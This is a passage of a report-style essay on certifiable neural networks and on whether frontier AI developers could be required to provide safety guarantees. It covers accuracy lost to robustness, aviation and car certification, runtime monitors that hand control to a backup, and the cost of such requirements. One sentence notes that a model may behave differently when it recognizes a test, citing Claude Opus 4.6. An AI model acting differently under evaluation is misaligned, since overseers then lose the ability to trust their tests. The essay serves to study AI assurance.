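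The accuracy lost to robustness depends on the task. Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of the ten most robust networks with that of the best ordinary network. The average gap was 5.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 21.2 on CIFAR-100 and 13.1 on ImageNet, where the radius was only 4/255. Some of the gap comes from the robust networks' older architectures. Across all 98 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, the average gap is 12.0 points against the best ordinary network but 7.6 against ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture.

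### Loose bounds and hard optimization

Loose bounds probably explain much of the accuracy lost by interval-trained networks, whose weights have to keep the intervals tight. SortNet, which can be certified without intervals, has a certified accuracy about 6 points higher. Generated images also helped SortNet, but performance became much worse when Altstidl and colleagues added them to a method that propagates bounds. This suggests that the bounds already restrict such networks too much for them to use the extra images.

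Some of the loss also comes from hard optimization, since training with tighter bounds has usually produced worse networks. Better settings alone don't solve this. After Kaulen and colleagues retuned the methods, certified accuracy at 8/255 was still near 35%. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the four methods they tuned all scored between 93.2% and 94.0%, and plain IBP scored highest. They conclude that interval-based training has probably reached its limit on that benchmark. A different way of training with tight bounds could still do better.

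For 1-Lipschitz networks, optimization seems to be a smaller obstacle. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) trained one on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 passes through the data. It reached almost perfect certified accuracy on its training images, even at an ℓ2 radius of 1, but did much worse on test images. They also trained a single architecture with different settings of one loss function. One setting gave 93.2% clean accuracy and no certificates at a radius of 36/255, and another gave 76.8% clean and 61.7% certified accuracy. The architecture can therefore fit training images robustly and classify new images accurately, but it fails to classify new images robustly, which suggests a shortage of data.

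### Too little data

Prach and Lampert proved that robust learning can need vastly more data than ordinary learning. In their construction, each input has many large coordinates, randomly set to 1 or −1, and one tiny coordinate. The label is the sign of the tiny coordinate. The large coordinates also determine the label, but through an arbitrary table with a separate entry for every combination of their values.

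An ordinary classifier can use the tiny coordinate alone, but a small perturbation can erase that coordinate, so a robust classifier has to learn the table. With 22 large coordinates, the table has about 4.2 million entries, and 50,000 training examples cover at most 1.2% of them. Any learning method can only guess the rest, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists.

CIFAR-10 is less extreme but has a similar structure. Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. The directions after the first 512 account for only 2% of the variation. Given only these directions, an ordinary network still classified 85% of test images correctly, while a 1-Lipschitz network certified only 9% even of its training images. Ordinary networks can thus rely on patterns too faint for a robust network to use.

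The researchers trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes, keeping total computation fixed. Each doubling of the number of images raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 by about 5 points. Adding computation without data helped much less, and the benefit shrank as more was added. If the gain per doubling stayed at 5 points, raising certified accuracy from 62% to the 94% clean accuracy of their ordinary network would take between six and seven doublings, or roughly 4 million images. But the gain has to shrink as accuracy approaches 100%, as it did in their MNIST experiments.

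Nobody has 4 million real CIFAR-10 images, so researchers generate them, but generated images raise accuracy less than real ones. Altstidl and colleagues added 5 million generated images to the training data of LOT, another 1-Lipschitz network. This made the dataset about 100 times larger, but certified accuracy at 36/255 rose only from 64.4% to 69.1%. At 5 points per doubling, it would have risen by 33 points. They saw little further improvement beyond 1 million generated images, regardless of model size.

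One reason may be that generated images add little new information. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) suggests that they help because they are easier to classify on average, which lets the network learn a robust boundary instead of fitting hard examples. Another possible reason is that the networks had stopped overfitting. In Altstidl and colleagues' experiments, certified accuracy rose most where generated images most reduced the gap between training and test accuracy. Once that gap is nearly gone, more images of the same kind can't help much, and further gains have to come from larger models or better methods.

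### Small models, small budgets and unsuitable hardware

Larger models have since delivered some of those gains. At the same ℓ2 radius, the record on CIFAR-10 rose from about 70% in 2023 to 81.7% in 2026, when Hu and colleagues used generated images to train LipNeXt, a network with 512 million parameters. The plateau that Altstidl and colleagues found was therefore a limit of the networks they were able to train. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) also argues on theoretical grounds that stable classifiers need more parameters than it takes to fit the training data.

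Nobody has reported a comparable test of network size at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Altstidl and colleagues did not enlarge SortNet because the computation in its fully connected layers grows with the square of their width, so its 41.78% could partly reflect limited computation. In June 2026, Melis and colleagues still listed SortNet's original 40.39% as the highest certified accuracy at this radius.

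Unsuitable hardware is a major reason weight-sparse networks need so much computation, but it explains less of the accuracy gap for 1-Lipschitz networks. LipNeXt, for example, runs efficiently on current chips but is still far less accurate on ImageNet than an ordinary ResNet-50.

### How far scale could raise robust accuracy

The most detailed forecast covers networks without certificates. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the model and the dataset:

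loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, while E is the loss that remains at unlimited scale. In their version, B and E also depend on the quality of the generated images. When quality is high, the best use of a larger budget is to grow the model and the dataset at about the same rate.

The law showed that earlier record networks were too large for their datasets. A network with a better balance between size and data matched the previous record with 20% less training computation. A larger run, with more than 10²¹ floating-point operations (FLOPs, single additions or multiplications), raised the record to 73.71%.

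Bartoldson and colleagues forecast that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, even with unlimited training images of perfect quality. Reaching that plateau would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, which they put at 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 chips. This is tens of thousands of times the computation usually estimated for training GPT-4. Between their record network and the plateau, each tenfold increase in computation would add less than 2 points on average. The forecast extrapolates to a billion times the computation of their largest training run, so the exact figure deserves little trust. It also assumes that the training method stays the same.

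Progress since then has been slow. The RobustBench record that Bunzel lists, 75.28%, is only 1.6 points higher and uses the same architecture, WideResNet-94-16. Bunzel's July 2026 comparison includes no CIFAR-10 network published after 2024 at this radius, which may reflect fading interest as well as difficulty. Altstidl and colleagues left a scaling law for certified accuracy to future work, but they expect certified accuracy to be considerably harder to scale. Their certified networks stopped improving at about 1 million generated images, whereas adversarial training had kept improving up to 100 million.

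Part of the gap may come from a real conflict between accuracy and robustness, because a perturbation of 8/255 can change what a small image appears to show. Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team and GPT-4 classify the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. They judged 727 invalid because the original label no longer clearly fitted. Assuming people would get all the other attacked images right, average human accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the law's plateau. This is a small study, and the attacks targeted the network, so attacks designed to fool people might lower the human figure. But invalid images explain only a small part of the loss. Without them, the network's accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, still far below the human average of 96.46% on the remaining images. A conflict that lowers human accuracy by about 10 points can't account for the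 58-point gap between ordinary and certified accuracy.

### Telling a transitional cost from a fundamental one

If the accuracy loss is transitional, the gap between ordinary and certified networks at a fixed radius will keep shrinking towards zero as training computation grows, whereas if the loss is fundamental, the gap will level off above zero. A certifiable design might also reach any given accuracy but always need, say, 100 times as much computation as an ordinary network. Such a design could meet the standard of equal accuracy, but never that of equal accuracy at equal compute.

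CIFAR-10 is a poor dataset for this graph. Ordinary networks already classify 99.5% of its images correctly, so any improvement in certified networks narrows the gap. On ImageNet, and even more in language, ordinary networks have had room to improve at the same time.

Even if the lost accuracy shrinks with scale, it may shrink too slowly to disappear within any realistic budget. Doubling LipNeXt from 1 to 2 billion parameters raised its clean accuracy on ImageNet by 1.1 points at the smaller radius. If every further doubling did the same, it would match ResNet-50 after about 17 more, with some 260 trillion parameters.

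| Design | What more scale has done | Best current reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval training, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Certified accuracy stuck near 35%; generated data hurts | Fundamental for this method |
| SortNet, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Small gain from data; larger versions untested | Undecided |
| 1-Lipschitz networks, small ℓ2 radii | Steady gains from width and data | Transitional, but slow on ImageNet |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ 8/255 (no proof) | Slow gains towards a predicted 90% | Mostly transitional, at an impractical price |
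| Randomized smoothing | Better denoisers reduce the accuracy loss; each certificate still takes thousands of runs | Lasting extra computation |
| Weight-sparse language models | Wider models improve; chips still favour dense ones | Lasting extra computation, of unknown size |
| Language models with a Lipschitz bound | One main size tested | Too little evidence |

In the first row, "fundamental" applies to the method rather than to certification in general. SortNet already exceeds 35%, and the theorems on interval proofs allow much better networks than training has found. The evidence that the accuracy loss is temporary is strongest at ℓ2 radii so small that the certified changes to the input are invisible.

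### Whether AI-assisted research could close the gap

AI systems now carry out parts of machine-learning research and write long computer-checked proofs. Certifiable networks are a promising target for them because a program can score each attempt. Researchers can use the certificates to check whether a new layer or loss raises certified accuracy, without trusting the system that proposed it. The largest gains have also come as much from new ideas, such as SortNet's sorting neurons, as from size. AI has already helped with verifiers, including the one that took second place for the Stony Brook team in the 2026 contest.

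AI could also make it less work to prove certifiers correct, which Tobler and colleagues have done, and to write compact proofs like those for small transformers, which people have so far had to work out by hand.

But faster proof-writing does not remove the main obstacles. Proving a theorem about a type of network is different from certifying one trained network, whose millions of weights may follow no pattern that a short proof could use. The NP-completeness results also apply to verifiers that AI writes. Even with a perfect verifier, most of the accuracy lost by making networks verifiable would still be lost.

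Automated search has had mixed results so far. The search by Kaulen and colleagues helped at small radii but hardly raised certified accuracy at 8/255. It could only adjust existing methods, though, whereas an AI researcher could also invent new ones. For adversarial training, efficiency would have to improve 10,000-fold to bring the predicted 10³⁰ FLOPs down to 10²⁶, which is within reach of frontier developers. By comparison, Bartoldson and colleagues got a 20% saving from better planning.

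AI also speeds up research on ordinary networks. This hardly matters on CIFAR-10, where those networks make almost no errors. But certifiable language models would have to improve faster than the most capable ones to catch up. Their starting point is a 145-million-parameter model that loses nearly half its accuracy under a tight bound.

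## What aviation and automotive certification shows about accepting lost capability

If provable networks remain less capable than ordinary ones, developers will probably use them only where they are required to. Aviation is the main precedent for such a requirement. Aviation regulators have so far kept neural networks out of functions whose failure could bring down an aircraft, and manufacturers go without whatever capability those networks could have added. But neither aviation nor car regulators require proof that a system behaves correctly for every input. They accept weaker evidence, which is convincing largely because each system has one narrow job.

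### How aviation ties evidence to danger

Engineers who want to certify an airliner first list the ways each function can fail and classify the worst effect of each failure. This class determines how rare the failure must be and how thoroughly developers must check the software. DO-178C, the 2011 standard for airborne software that American and European regulators both accept, has five levels:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Usual limit per flight hour | Code that tests must exercise |
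|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | Every condition, shown to change a decision by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | Every decision, with each outcome |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | No requirement |
| E | No effect on safety | None | No requirement |

The limits in the third column apply to whole systems, including their hardware. DO-178C sets no failure rate for software, because tests could not confirm one. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, a manufacturer would need to test for about 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure.

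Developers instead have to meet a list of objectives, 71 at level A and 26 at level D. They must trace code back to requirements and measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests exercise. If no test reaches a piece of code, there may be no requirement for it. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the engines are idling. At level C, one test in which both conditions hold may be enough to run every statement. Level A also requires two more tests, each with only one condition false, to show that either condition can block reverse thrust by itself.

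None of this amounts to proof. DO-333, a supplement to the standard, lets developers replace some tests with formal proofs, but no level requires them to.

### Why learned components fit poorly

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects designers to derive each detailed requirement from a more general one. A trained network, however, has no line of code that corresponds to a requirement. According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, learning breaks the links between requirements, because nobody can trace thousands of weights back to the system's purpose.

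Structural coverage is also meaningless for a neural network, because the program that runs the network performs the same multiplications and additions for every input. A single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) also argues that DO-178C assumes software is deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, and that neural networks violate this assumption. This objection is weaker, since a network with fixed weights can be deterministic. The real difficulty is that nobody can tell from the network's requirements what it will do on untried inputs.

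The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants evidence that a system has no safety gaps anywhere in its operating domain, the range of conditions it is designed for. It suggests, as one approach, dividing this domain into small boxes and checking the data and the network's stability in each. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) warns that this becomes very hard with many inputs. With ten slices per input, five inputs give 100,000 boxes and twenty give 100 billion billion.

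### What regulators allow in 2026

Both regulators effectively require developers to freeze a network before approval. The FAA considers "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, certifiable under existing regulations with new methods of assurance. It treats "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation, as a research topic. Developers may collect data in flight and retrain a network on the ground, but each new version needs its own safety assurance. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, for its *Navigating the Runway*, that it does not permit learning during operation in certified environments.

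They also start with functions whose failure would do little harm. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote an EASA manager saying the agency will initially accept no learned components at levels A or B. It accepts only supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples before deployment.

The FAA assesses neural networks case by case. The best-known example is a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes and replaces an algorithm that needed much more computation. Its function is classed as level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins had to describe the training data, the training process and the operating conditions, and present test results showing that the network met its requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the network was held to the usual rigour for its level.

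EASA is writing general rules for AI first. It classifies AI by how much it leaves to people: Level 1 assists them, Level 2 cooperates with them under their oversight, and Level 3 can operate with little or no human intervention. Its first proposed rules, published in November 2025, cover Levels 1 and 2. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments closed in March 2026, that EASA had not responded by September, and that a second proposal will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. That September, EASA (2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators that the evidence should be proportionate to the risk and to how much people rely on the system.

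In June, EASA (2026) also opened a consultation on guidance for Level 3 and for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. However, in the Halldale article, Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez says that EASA expects no approvals above Level 1 before 2035, and none until 2050 for systems that people cannot override.

The joint standard for machine learning is also late. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are developing it under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025, they aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). By late October 2026 it was still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gave December 31 as the target. The first version will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on what evidence is enough for A and B.

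Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks the draft emphasizes the development process too much and the finished network too little. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as expected error and sensitivity to changes in the input. Certificates could provide evidence about sensitivity, but so could tests. In a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues propose an alternative based on "overarching properties". These require that the intended behaviour is the right one, that the system implements it, and that anything extra in the system is harmless.

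### ACAS Xu: a table, 45 networks and what the proofs missed

Researchers have verified prototypes of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, more thoroughly than any other learned aviation system. Its designers modelled encounters between two aircraft mathematically and computed a score for every possible advisory in each situation on a fine grid. The system looks up the current situation in the resulting table and picks the advisory with the best score.

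The table is too large for the computers on most aircraft. The original calculation fills hundreds of gigabytes (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, 2026). A version about 180 times smaller still exceeds 2 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to imitate the table, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), the networks together take up about 3 megabytes, nearly 700 times less than the reduced table.

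A table can be checked entry by entry, but a network also gives answers between the entries, and these can be wrong. In 2017 Katz and colleagues used their verifier, Reluplex, to check networks against ten properties. One requires a strong right turn if an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Another forbids "clear of conflict" if the intruder is straight ahead and coming closer. They proved most of the properties for the networks they tested. But nearly all of the 36 networks tested for one property failed it, because they rated "clear of conflict" as the worst of the five advisories in some encounters with a distant and much slower intruder.

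*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* describes further work with Reluplex that found 125 regions of inputs in which the advisory provably never changes. The work also ruled out particular wrong advisories in another 52 regions.

Each of these proofs covers a single advisory at one moment, but a collision results from a series of advisories and the aircraft's movements between them. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) therefore argues that a proof of safety must include the aircraft's dynamics.

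When researchers did include them, the early prototype failed. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) gives an example in which a drone flying at 114 feet per second and an intruder flying at 1,100 start about 12 miles apart at the same altitude. The drone has already cleared the intruder's path, and for seven seconds the system correctly reports no conflict. It then advises a weak right turn, and its advice eventually leads the drone back into the intruder's path and a near mid-air collision. Each of the ten properties covers only certain encounters, so proving them all would not have ruled out this failure.

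Christensen and colleagues study a different solution, called a Safety Net. They compare a network with the table at every grid point and store its mistakes in a smaller table. The system checks the smaller table first and uses the network only for situations not listed there. In their best designs, the network gets at least 97% of the entries right. The combined system is almost 1,000 times smaller than the full table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than 10 times smaller for vertical ones.

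The guarantee here requires extra memory but doesn't reduce performance, because the combined system gives the same advice as the table. However, it holds only at the grid points. The study also uses simplified open-source systems, and the horizontal one fixes both aircraft's speeds. The real systems can have up to 10,000 times as many situations. An earlier Safety Net covered the continuous regions between grid points, but only for fixed speeds and a single value of the time input.

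The method requires the full table, which lists the right answer for every situation on the grid. Few other tasks are specified this completely, and no such table could exist for a chatbot.

### Letting a simple controller override a complex one

Runtime assurance lets engineers use a complex controller, such as a neural network, without verifying it. The controller flies the aircraft while a simple monitor checks whether the aircraft is still in a safe state. If the aircraft is about to leave the safe region, the monitor hands control to a simple backup controller. Engineers need to verify only the monitor, the switch and the backup. The UK's Military Aviation Authority (2025) says it cannot yet prescribe how to close the gaps in verifying AI without "architectural mitigation", and runtime assurance is one form of this.

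The complex controller can't use the system's full range, because the monitor has to step in while the backup can still recover, and the backup is often less capable. Suppose a drone can see 35 metres ahead and takes half a second to react. If its learned controller can brake at 8 metres per second squared, the drone could fly at 20 metres per second and still stop before an obstacle. But if engineers have verified the backup only for braking at 4 metres per second squared, the drone must stay below about 15 metres per second, a quarter slower, even if the learned controller never makes a mistake.

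Careful design can keep the loss of capability small. The F-16 fighter has a system that takes over if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Its designers made it wait until almost the last moment so that it would not interfere with normal flying. It has saved more than ten pilots.

But a monitor must recognize danger by simple means, such as comparing altitude with a map of the terrain. If recognizing the danger requires a neural network, for instance to interpret a camera image, engineers have to verify that network instead. A chatbot has an easy backup, which is to refuse, but it is much harder to build a simple monitor that can tell whether advice or code is dangerous.

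### Cars: statistics and safety cases

Carmakers use three main international standards. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. Carmakers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. These ratings determine which of four levels of rigour is required, from A to D, with D the strictest.

ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, such as a camera system failing to recognize a white lorry against a bright sky. Developers have to search for situations that trigger such errors and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends both approaches to AI, including the choice of training data and monitoring after release. It calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough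 for a particular use. That evidence could include a formal proof, but it can also include simulations, track tests and records from the road.

Approval rules for automated driving follow the same approach. Since 2023, UN Regulation 157 has let cars drive themselves on motorways at up to 130 kilometres per hour without constant supervision. Authorities audit the manufacturer's safety management, review its documents, test the car and compare the car's performance with that of a competent and careful human driver. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles suggest a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. The United States requires no federal approval of driving software before sale. Manufacturers certify their own compliance with vehicle standards, and some states, such as California, issue permits for driverless operation.

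Statistics can support such decisions because human drivers set a fairly low standard. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven on US roads. A company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its automated cars have a lower death rate. A fleet of 5,000 robotaxis that each cover 50,000 miles a year could drive that far in one year. The result would apply only to the roads the fleet used and, strictly speaking, only to the software version tested.

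### Why manufacturers accepted the cost

Safety rules in aviation apply to every competitor. An airline cannot carry passengers in an uncertified airliner, so a manufacturer gains little by skipping an expensive check. Regulators also rely on shared standards to accept one another's approvals. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that if American and European rules for machine learning diverge, the cost of certifying the technology twice would probably keep it out of aircraft.

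Accidents also make the benefits of certification visible. Investigators recover flight recorders and publish the causes of a crash, and regulators can ground every aircraft of the same type. Regulators can also take cars off the road. In October 2023, a robotaxi from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

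The operating domain is narrow, too, as it is for ACAS Xu, so engineers can say in advance what a system should do.

Perhaps most important, manufacturers could give up much computing capability and still deliver a working product. A flight management computer with 512 megabytes of memory has less than a tenth as much as many phones, but the aircraft still reaches its destination. Collins's network reduces the computing resources needed for a calculation, and pilots could manage without it. By contrast, people use a general-purpose AI model for its capability, so a certified version that loses nearly half its accuracy would probably find few buyers.

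### How far the precedent carries over to general-purpose AI

In aviation, the required evidence depends on what a component does. But a general-purpose model may draft a birthday message for one user and change a factory's settings for another, so a regulator would have to judge it by its most dangerous plausible use or certify each use separately. Starting with low-risk functions, as the FAA does, works only if something prevents people from using the model for riskier ones.

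The number of possible inputs is also far larger. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 20 tokens, so dividing the operating domain into boxes is infeasible.

The requirement for frozen learning applies better to the most capable AI systems. Developers usually fix a model's weights before release, so the model counts as "learned" AI in the FAA's sense. But they often replace models within months, and each new version would need new evidence. A model's behaviour can also change while its weights stay fixed, if it gains access to new tools or stores notes from earlier conversations.

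Rules for AI are harder to enforce on everyone than rules for aircraft or cars, because users can reach a model in another country over the internet or download its weights. The harm may also be harder to notice. A crash happens at a known place and time, but nobody may ever learn that a chatbot gave thousands of people slightly worse medical advice.

Certification can also fail where conditions favour it, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the nose down if that sensor indicated it was too high. Boeing classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" rather than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and respond within seconds. It later gave MCAS about four times as much control over the tail, and many of the FAA staff involved did not know. In October 2018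 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered the software repeatedly on two flights, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Boeing was also under pressure to compete with a new Airbus model and wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training. Boeing and Airbus were subject to the same rules, but this did not remove the competitive pressure.

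As far as investigators could tell, MCAS did what its requirements specified. Neither full structural coverage nor a formal proof that the code met those requirements would have revealed the problem, because the errors were in the requirements and in the assumptions about pilots. Certifying general-purpose AI risks the same kind of error, since its requirements are much harder to state than the conditions for lowering an aircraft's nose.

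Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide, and the FAA kept it on the ground for 20 months while Boeing redesigned the flight-control software to compare two sensors. Regulators could ground the fleet because they knew where every aircraft was and who operated it. Nobody can recall an AI model that way once people have downloaded its weights.

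## Whether to require guarantees from frontier developers

Aviation regulators can insist on expensive evidence because they can keep an uncertified airliner on the ground. Some researchers want governments to demand even stronger evidence from frontier developers, in the form of a mathematical guarantee that a system is safe. No law in the European Union or the United States required such a guarantee in December 2026. Requiring one makes sense only if someone can state and prove a useful guarantee for a general-purpose system, and if the rule binds every serious developer.

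### The argument for a mandate

The argument has four premises:

1. Unsafe frontier systems could do catastrophic harm.
2. Testing cannot rule this out.
3. Developers can obtain guarantees that do rule it out, at a bearable cost.
4. Governments can make all serious competitors follow the rule.

Many people at frontier developers accept that the danger is real. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the risks. Smaller harms are already cheap to cause. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of research on models that anyone can download, reports that one such model turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

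Testing is not enough to rule out rare failures. If a developer samples a million real conversations at random and finds no dangerous answer, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in a million. At a billion conversations a day, that still allows up to about 3,000 failures daily. Attackers also choose their prompts deliberately rather than at random, and a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognized tests internally. Besides seeking proofs, developers can monitor their models, restrict who uses them or delay a release.

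The claim that the cost is bearable is the weakest of the four, because it depends on suitable guarantees existing, and nobody has yet certified a large language model as a whole.

### The safety tax

A safety tax is the extra cost, lost capability or delay that a safety requirement causes. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, described two ways to deal with it: researchers can lower the tax, or society can get developers to accept it. Researchers working on certifiable networks are trying to lower the tax, while a mandate would require developers to accept it.

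Guarantees can make a system harder to produce or less useful once it is finished. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Hubinger called a proposal training-competitive if developers could produce the system without falling behind their rivals, and performance-competitive if the result would do what people want from advanced AI. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) keeps the distinction but calls training competitiveness "implementation competitiveness". Weight-sparse networks fall short mainly on training competitiveness, and the language model with a tight Lipschitz bound falls short on performance competitiveness. Randomized smoothing doesn't fit neatly into either category, because most of its extra computation happens each time someone needs a certificate.

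A large enough increase in training cost also reduces performance. If an ordinary training run costs $1 billion, a design that needs 100 times the computation would cost $100 billion, which no developer is likely to spend. A developer using that design would instead train a much weaker model and wait for prices to fall.

### From a compute penalty to a delay

Weight-sparse language models, with their 100- to 1,000-fold compute penalty, can illustrate how long that wait might be. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. It fell 13-fold a year. If sparse models get cheaper at the same rate, the time until one costs as much as an equally capable ordinary model costs today is

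delay = log(penalty) / log(yearly fall)

A 100-fold penalty gives 2/1.114, or about 1.8 years, and a 1,000-fold penalty gives about 2.7 years.

For example, suppose an answer costs one cent from an ordinary model and one dollar from a sparse model of the same ability. After 1.8 years, the sparse model's answer costs one cent, but the ordinary model's costs a hundredth of a cent. The sparse model is still 1.8 years behind, and it will stay behind as long as its answers cost more than the ordinary model's.

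The rate of decline is uncertain and not constant. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a new capability falls 75-fold a year at first, but two years later it falls only 4.7-fold a year. If the rate falls smoothly from the first figure to the second and then stays there, the delay is 1.4 years for a 100-fold penalty and 2.7 years for a 1,000-fold one. Prices also include profits and subsidies, so they may not follow costs closely.

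Other sources measure different things. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also tracks prices but finds a slower fall. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) isolates the part of the fall in open models' prices that comes from better algorithms instead of better hardware. A newsletter essay, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, estimates how fast the training compute for a fixed capability is shrinking, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports how fast the largest training runs are growing. The delays in this table follow from the same formula:

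| Measure | Yearly factor | Delay at 100× | Delay at 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a benchmark score, Roodman and Bye | 13 | 1.8 years | 2.7 years |
| Price of a benchmark score, lower estimate | 5–10 | 2.0–2.9 years | 3.0–4.3 years |
| Price, algorithms only | 3.2 | 3.9 years | 5.9 years |
| Training compute for a fixed capability, best guess | 10 | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| Same, 80% range | 2–50 | 1.2–6.6 years | 1.8–10 years |
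| Compute in the largest training runs | 5 | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |

All these figures assume that sparse models would benefit from progress as much as ordinary ones do. This is plausible for better training data, which the newsletter essay considers a large part of recent progress, but less plausible for methods and chips that suit dense networks. In the extreme case, a sparse design would gain only from improvements in chip performance per dollar, which Epoch AI estimates at 1.49-fold a year. Making up a 100-fold penalty would then take about 12 years, and a 1,000-fold penalty about 17.

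The calculation also assumes that the penalty stays the same at any size, although Gao and colleagues measured it on small models of Python code. They also measured the penalty for making circuits readable, not for producing certificates. The delay for a frontier model with a real guarantee is therefore unknown, and the range of 1.8 to 2.7 years only indicates how much a penalty of this size would matter.

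### How much delay a developer could afford

A lag of two years would be very long in this industry. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the score of each leading open-weight model. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months in 2026, and by six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

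These lags may be underestimates, since *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Even if the true lag were six months rather than 93 days, a developer that adopted only sparse networks would be selling a model far less capable than those anyone could download for free.

Anthropic recently accepted a much shorter delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial" because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A lag of 1.8 to 2.7 years is 16 to 23 times as long as six weeks, and it would last beyond a single model.

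People who want AI to slow down may count part of the safety tax as a benefit if it applies to every developer. Amodei's September essay argued that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, and a 100-fold penalty on every developer would set the frontier back by about that much. His proposal that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for their own AI research would cause a shorter delay. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) bases its estimate for superintelligence (ASI) on a forecasting model. For people who only want more time, a pause would provide it without a new kind of network.

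### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most detailed case for guarantees does not depend on certifiable networks. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, start from the high safety standards that critical infrastructure already has to meet. They argue that AI systems that are at least as critical to safety should meet standards at least as strict, and that above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate safety. Their approach has three parts:

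- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model, ideally with a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

Suppose an AI system draws up tomorrow's schedule for a power grid. The world model contains the physics of the grid and the range of possible demand. The specification requires the chance of overloading any line to stay below one in a million. A verifier can check the schedule without examining the network that wrote it, so the network can be as large and opaque as its developer likes. This avoids most of the accuracy loss in certifiable networks, and Dalrymple and colleagues argue that such systems could remain competitive with those without guarantees.

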